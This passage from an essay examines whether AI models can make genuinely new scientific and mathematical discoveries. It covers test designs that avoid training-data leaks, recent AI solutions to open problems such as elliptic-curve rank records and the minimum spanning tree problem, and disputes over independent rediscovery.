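For materials, Uzunoglu and colleagues used the November 2024 version of the Materials Project, a public database of compounds, and tested models on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. The models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3, had both finished training on general text by August 2024. Each model received a compound's elements, its required properties and the unlabeled positions of its atoms, and had to give the exact formula. A "fact seen once" was a set of elements, such as iron and oxygen, with only one compound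 in the training examples. The researchers varied the share of such examples from 0 to 100% while keeping the total number of examples the same.

Gpt-oss-20b had sixteen attempts at each compound, and these are the percentages it found:

| Share of training examples seen once | With atom positions | Without atom positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 13.9% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 15.3% |
| 100% | 27.8% | 20.6% |

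In the genomics task, the models had to find a single change to a stretch of 200 DNA letters that would alter its activity by given amounts in three types of human cell. A sequence counted as seen once if no other training sequence shared more than 150 letters with it. Both models were trained on 20,000 examples and then on 4,000 more with written reasoning. They again found more correct changes as the share of sequences seen once rose, whether they had one attempt or sixteen.

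Uzunoglu and colleagues ruled out the simplest alternative explanation, that such examples are just more varied. They built training sets of 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 combinations of elements, changed only how many of those combinations appeared once, and still found the effect. When they showed the models the same examples three or five times, the effect disappeared and the models' calibration got worse, as the theory predicts. Training on DNA alone did not help with materials.

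The effect is real but modest. Most of the gain for materials came between 50% and 100%, and the gain below 50% was about the size of the measurement error. A model still found 21% of the compounds when no set of elements appeared exactly once in its training data. The percentages also do not directly test the bound, because the formula describes what a model produces unprompted, and these models received a detailed specification.

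A more basic limit is that Good's method estimates how much more of the same kind of thing remains to be seen. An unrecorded compound of iron and oxygen is like a bird that a birdwatcher has not yet seen, but general relativity was not missing from the physics of 1911 merely by chance. Uzunoglu and colleagues note that their prediction may not hold when the test comes from a different distribution than the training examples. Their results show that language models can go beyond their training text to closely related true statements, much as Ogburn's inventors combined known elements, but not how far beyond it they can go.

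### What a fair test would need

Uzunoglu and colleagues counted a success only when a model gave exactly the answer that people later recorded, so every success was a multiple in the sense used for human discoveries. A model that proposed an excellent compound nobody has made would have scored nothing, a limitation they acknowledge. The Hassabis test has the same limitation. In 1911 the evidence did not rule out a theory like Nordström's, and a model that produced one would have done as well as a very good physicist of the time. A strict examiner would still fail it.

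Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, uses a more forgiving method, borrowed from investors who test trading strategies on past prices. A system receives only papers from before a chosen date and writes research questions, which nobody may edit afterwards. A judge then compares them with later papers and decides whether scientists answered each question, partly answered it, asked it themselves or ignored it, and whether its premise turned out to be true. The main example uses astronomy papers, 2,512 from before the end of 2020 and 1,891 from after. One system wrote ten questions, and later papers took up all ten. In one question, the system challenged a published claim that a distant planet's atmosphere has very little water, and three later analyses refuted that claim.

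In a larger trial, Mao found that later papers took up 73% of questions that a program had made by filling in templates at random, so being taken up means little. Language models asked directly for questions reached 96%, but scientists had answered only 15% of their questions and refuted the premises of none. When programs first looked for conflicts and gaps in the published evidence, scientists had answered 39% of their questions and refuted the premises of 13%. Mao also tried four cutoff dates between 2010 and 2024. At every date, the language models' questions were the closest in wording to later papers, but scientists had answered them no more often than the random ones. He attributes this to the models' memory of text from the period they were supposed to predict, which helped them match popular topics but not foresee particular results.

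Deciding what counts as success was harder than expected. Two people who labelled the same questions agreed only slightly more than chance, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Leading AI models agreed with one another at 0.60, so checking one AI judge against another would have made the labels look much more reliable than they are.

A fair version of the Hassabis test would need several things that no vintage model has had so far. The training text would have to stop before the step at issue, include the languages in which physicists wrote, and be clean enough that the equations are intact. The model would need to show that it can carry out a long derivation on problems whose solutions are in its text. The testers could not hint at the answer, since asking about a man in a falling lift gives away most of what Einstein had to think of. The model would have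 to choose the best of its theories itself, and the testers would have to fix the number of attempts in advance and report all the failures.

Testing models on discoveries of varying difficulty, instead of general relativity alone, would also help. Several discoveries after talkie's cutoff had more than one discoverer, such as the 1936 analyses of computation by Church, Turing and Post, and linear programming, which Kantorovich and Dantzig found separately. Shannon's theorem about noisy channels came a little later, and nobody else is known to have found it independently. If larger vintage models found these shared discoveries but kept missing Shannon's theorem, that would suggest they can do only what many well-placed people could do. If they also found the theorem, it would be hard to argue that the training text sets the limit.

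Two kinds of test avoid leaks altogether. Shalyt and colleagues suggest making up artificial worlds with hidden laws and asking a system to find them. No book could contain the answer, but the designers may well choose laws that resemble known physics. The other kind uses research that has not yet been published. In August 2026 Mao published 200 research questions from four generators, with a record of the papers each generator could use, and he will score them against what scientists publish between 2027 and 2030.

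## What AI solutions to open problems show about novelty

Mathematics allows a leak-free test without waiting until 2030. If a problem is open, no book contains its solution, so a model that solves it can't be repeating one. But it can be hard to know whether a problem is open. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some had been solved years earlier without anyone updating their status. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Bloom pointed out that the model had found solutions already in print.

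An old solution is much less likely to go unnoticed when the problem is famous. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post by djbinder (2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with internal versions of the company's model Claude, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spaced.

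This ranking is a better sample than a list of AI successes because it includes problems that nobody has solved. But it contains only questions that people have often asked. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) uses older lists such as Hilbert's in the same way, and treats them as a crude measure.

### Counterexamples

For part of 2026, AI seemed to be mainly good at refuting conjectures. In May an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge lists two more refutations from late July, of a 30-year-old conjecture about routing goods through networks and a 153-year-old one about electric charges. A sceptic could say that a computer had simply tried cases until it found a counterexample.

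djbinder found no support for this. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had produced over the previous decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found nearly the same share in the largest single release. On 6 October OpenAI published papers on 372 problems, and only 78 of the results (21%) were counterexamples. Most of the others were general proofs, which no amount of checking individual cases can supply.

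OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total cost per success, including failures, was between about $1,100 and $11,000. In Weitzman's model of growth, progress is limited by how many possible ideas people can afford to test, and these tests were very cheap.

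### Elliptic curves and spanning trees

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ + *Ax* + *B*. Mathematicians want the points where *x* and *y* are both fractions. A line through two such points normally meets the curve at a third, so a few starting points can generate infinitely many others. The rank is the number of independent starting points a curve needs. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit, so people look for curves with ever higher ranks (Bischoff, *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*).

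| Rank at least | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2006 | Noam Elkies |
| 29 | August 2024 | Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun |
| 30 | August 2026 | Claude, with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell |
| 31 | 23 August 2026 | Claude, with Alpöge and Howell |
| 32 | October 2026 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li |

Anyone can check such a record. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) gives the equation and 32 points, and a short calculation confirms that the points are independent.

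Finding the curve is much harder than checking it. Elkies's 2006 technique starts from a surface that can be sliced into elliptic curves that are all known to have many independent points. A computer then searches these curves for ones with more. A November article in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI, reported that the AI-assisted searches behind the last three records all used this technique. Its headline called the race a sign of AI's current limits.

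Epoch AI, a research group, had listed finding an elliptic curve of rank 30 as a challenge for AI. Its *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* expressed the hope that an AI solution would come from a useful new idea. The curves Claude found were new, but the method was Elkies's. Bischoff adds that the prompt was fairly simple, though Alpöge and Howell both know the field well. Eight weeks later Elkies and his colleagues regained the record, which suggests that Claude's advantage had been in searching. Finding more record curves also does little to show whether ranks have a limit.

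The minimum spanning tree problem is to connect a set of towns as cheaply as possible, given the price of every possible link. One method that always works is to start at any town and keep adding the cheapest link from the connected towns to one not yet connected. Vojtěch Jarník, Robert Prim and Edsger Dijkstra found this method independently, in 1930, 1957 and 1959.

The open question was how fast a computer could do this. It has to read every price, so it cannot do better than linear time, meaning time proportional to the number of links. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan achieved linear time with a method that makes random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle came extremely close without randomness. Two years later Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran described a non-random method that was within a constant factor of the fastest possible, but they could not work out how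 fast that was.

On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a non-random method that runs in linear time. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. If the new method works only by comparing prices, as the usual form of the problem requires, then Pettie and Ramachandran's 2002 method also runs in linear time, which no one had been able to prove.

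A longer search with the old technique would probably have produced the next elliptic curve record, but running the old spanning-tree methods for longer would not have produced a faster method. The model inherited the problem, the target and all the earlier methods, but so had the specialists who had worked on it for decades. Their credit to the AI shows that the ideas came from it, but not whether those ideas were combinations of older ones. Even if they were, finding a combination that experts had missed for so long would be a considerable discovery.

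### Where the parts came from

For some results in the October release, mathematicians have described the source of the ideas. The best known result concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The zeros that matter all lie in a strip where one coordinate, the real part, is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis says they all lie on the centre line of the strip. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at each edge. The OpenAI model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip contains no zeros.

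As a result, the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted number by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). For *x* = 10^24, that is about 10^21, compared with about 1.8 × 10^22 primes. The full hypothesis would reduce the possible error to about 10^12.

Leech and colleagues report that the 199-page proof contains a new sieve, a tool for counting the numbers that remain after others have been struck out. The paper's stated contribution is making two existing comparison methods compatible. One reaction Leech and colleagues quote on its originality was "nothing much", but the number theorist Frank Calegari called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". Both judgements can be right, because the first is about the parts and the second is about what the model did with them. Specialists had both methods and badly wanted the result, but none had made the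 methods work together.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite trick of his in an AI model's solutions to two problems that, he writes, "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object borrowed from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work. Both papers also appear in the solutions, which he calls "deeply creative". Sauer had spent years looking for unexpected uses of the trick, so this is good evidence that a model can find uses for a known idea that its inventor has missed.

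Another result in the release used parts that were not in the human record. Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, and since 1970 mathematicians have known that none exists. The same question about solutions in fractions stayed open. The obvious approach was to describe the whole numbers inside the fractions using equations, but nobody could do it. The model's 62-page proof avoids needing such a description and depends on two other new theorems from the same release. If AI results can serve as parts for further AI results, models that start from human knowledge need not be limited to recombining it.

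### Multiples among machines

In early 2026 Epoch AI published an open problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Dahlgren (2026), in *AI for mathematics*, reports that by late March researchers had obtained solutions from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. If each model produced its solution without access to the others, this is a multiple. It resembles the human multiples Merton collected, because the three companies train their models on much of the same public text, just as rival scientists read the same journals.

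Such cases should become common. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes a new procedure of finding an open problem that a respected mathematician has written down, pasting it into a public model with some encouragement, and waiting an hour or two. If each run has a 10% chance of success, 22 runs have a 90% chance of producing at least one solution. For a problem the model can solve, the rediscovery rate therefore rises from a few per cent a year to near certainty within days of someone deciding to try. However, two people who put the same question to the same model provide much weaker evidence of inevitability than Bell and Gray do, because both answers in effect come from one inventor.

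Sharing work with a model also makes independence harder to establish. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and a famous question was whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its internal model had solved the problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on it for a year with Alpöge, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to *anaguma's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, the two had already released computer-checked proofs of related results and had been putting all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster was concerned that OpenAI might have trained on those sessions.

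A similar dispute followed in biology. CRISPR is a defence that bacteria use against viruses, and biologists have adapted it for editing genes. In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic told the *New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

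If Anthropic is right, the enzyme system is an ordinary and unsurprising multiple, because both teams could search public databases for genes that resemble known ones. If the Anthropic team were people who had once heard about the Copenhagen work, forgetting might explain the overlap, as it did for Wallis's page numbers. But the company has records of what went into the model, so an outside auditor could settle the matter, which historians of the telephone could never do.

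People and AI can also beat each other's results too quickly for the word "multiple" to fit. Mackenzie (2026), in *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*, describes a person's new record on a problem related to twin primes, which OpenAI then beat. As with the elliptic curves, these were successive advances in the same line of work.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

In November 2017, long before AI had invented much, the AI researcher François Chollet, who later designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, published an essay against the idea that a machine could quickly make itself far more intelligent than humans. He argued that most of a person's intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions, so inventions come from civilisation as a whole. He wrote that billions of human brains had existed and none had designed anything more intelligent than itself. He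 also observed that science progresses at about the same pace even as the number of researchers grows, because new bottlenecks replace old ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied nine days later. He argued that civilisation depends on human brains, since a chimpanzee surrounded by the same books and tools does not learn physics. A fairly small difference between brains can therefore decide whether a culture accumulates knowledge at all, and he saw no reason to think that human brains were near the limit. He had also been struck by AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google DeepMind had described that October. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games or using the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over more than two thousand years. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version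 that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

The 2026 results support part of each argument. Chollet was right that inventors depend on what they inherit, as Sauer's trick and the two comparison methods show. But Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a single agent given a single prompt produced almost all of the 372 results. Thousands of mathematicians had access to the same literature for decades, so the new element was the reader, which is close to Yudkowsky's point about chimpanzees and books.

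Mathematics has no equivalent of his Go example yet, because all these models learned from human writing first. Go also has fixed rules and a definite winner. A computer can similarly check a mathematical proof, so a model can fail ten times for every success without misleading anybody, but most sciences have no such check.

Reading everything may be a new kind of ability. King (2026) recalls in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that in 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson read two groups of papers whose authors didn't cite one another. One group showed that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers go cold and numb, have unusually viscous blood. Nobody had connected the two findings. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found that it helped some patients. A model trained on both literatures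 is better placed to notice such connections than any one person.

### Many copies of one mind

Chollet contrasted one mind with a civilisation, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had earlier used swarms of 10,000 agents, and King expects thousands of AI scientists to work together on single problems. A swarm can be a collective brain only if the copies learn from one another. Otherwise it is just many separate attempts, like Price's blindfolded apple-pickers.

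Henrich's model of the Tasmanians may also apply to AI agents. In it, α is the skill lost in copying and β is the variation among learners. Agents can copy a file exactly, so α may be close to zero, and a team need not lose what one member has found. But copies of a single AI model tend to try similar things, which makes β small. Skill grows only with the logarithm of the number of learners, so a thousand times as many copies add only 6.9 × β. Derex and Boyd's players also did better when they were partly separated. A mixture of different AI models that work apart and occasionally compare results may therefore discover more than a much larger group of identical ones.

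Some problems need much less variety. Chiou's *Mathematicians use AI to find mysterious symmetries, solving decades-old problem* describes a race in which amateurs and mathematicians found examples for all 25,000 cases of one problem about the symmetries of equations. Work like this is easy to divide because nobody has to wait for anybody else's idea. Nearly all of the October results came from agents working alone, so they don't yet show that teams of agents help with harder problems.

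### Questions and observations

All 372 results answered questions that people had written down. King thinks people are still better at telling which questions are important and which are merely tractable, and scientists did not go on to answer most of the questions that language models generated in Mao's trial. Anderson calls a published list of open problems "a bullseye painted on your field". If mathematicians respond by keeping their best problems to themselves, the models will have fewer good questions to work on, at least until they can generate good questions themselves.

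People also have to understand an answer before they can combine it with other ideas. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers could do all sorts of new things with them, some of them practical. He adds that the alternative is to leave the understanding to AI as well. In that case, knowledge could keep growing without any increase in the part that people can use.

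Outside mathematics, a model also needs observations that may not exist yet. The Claude agents took 21 hours to find the enzyme system, but weeks later nobody knew what it did. Machines can make some of these observations. In the 2000s King's robot Adam proposed hypotheses about the genes of yeast, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, and carried them out, though each experiment still took as long as the yeast needed to grow.
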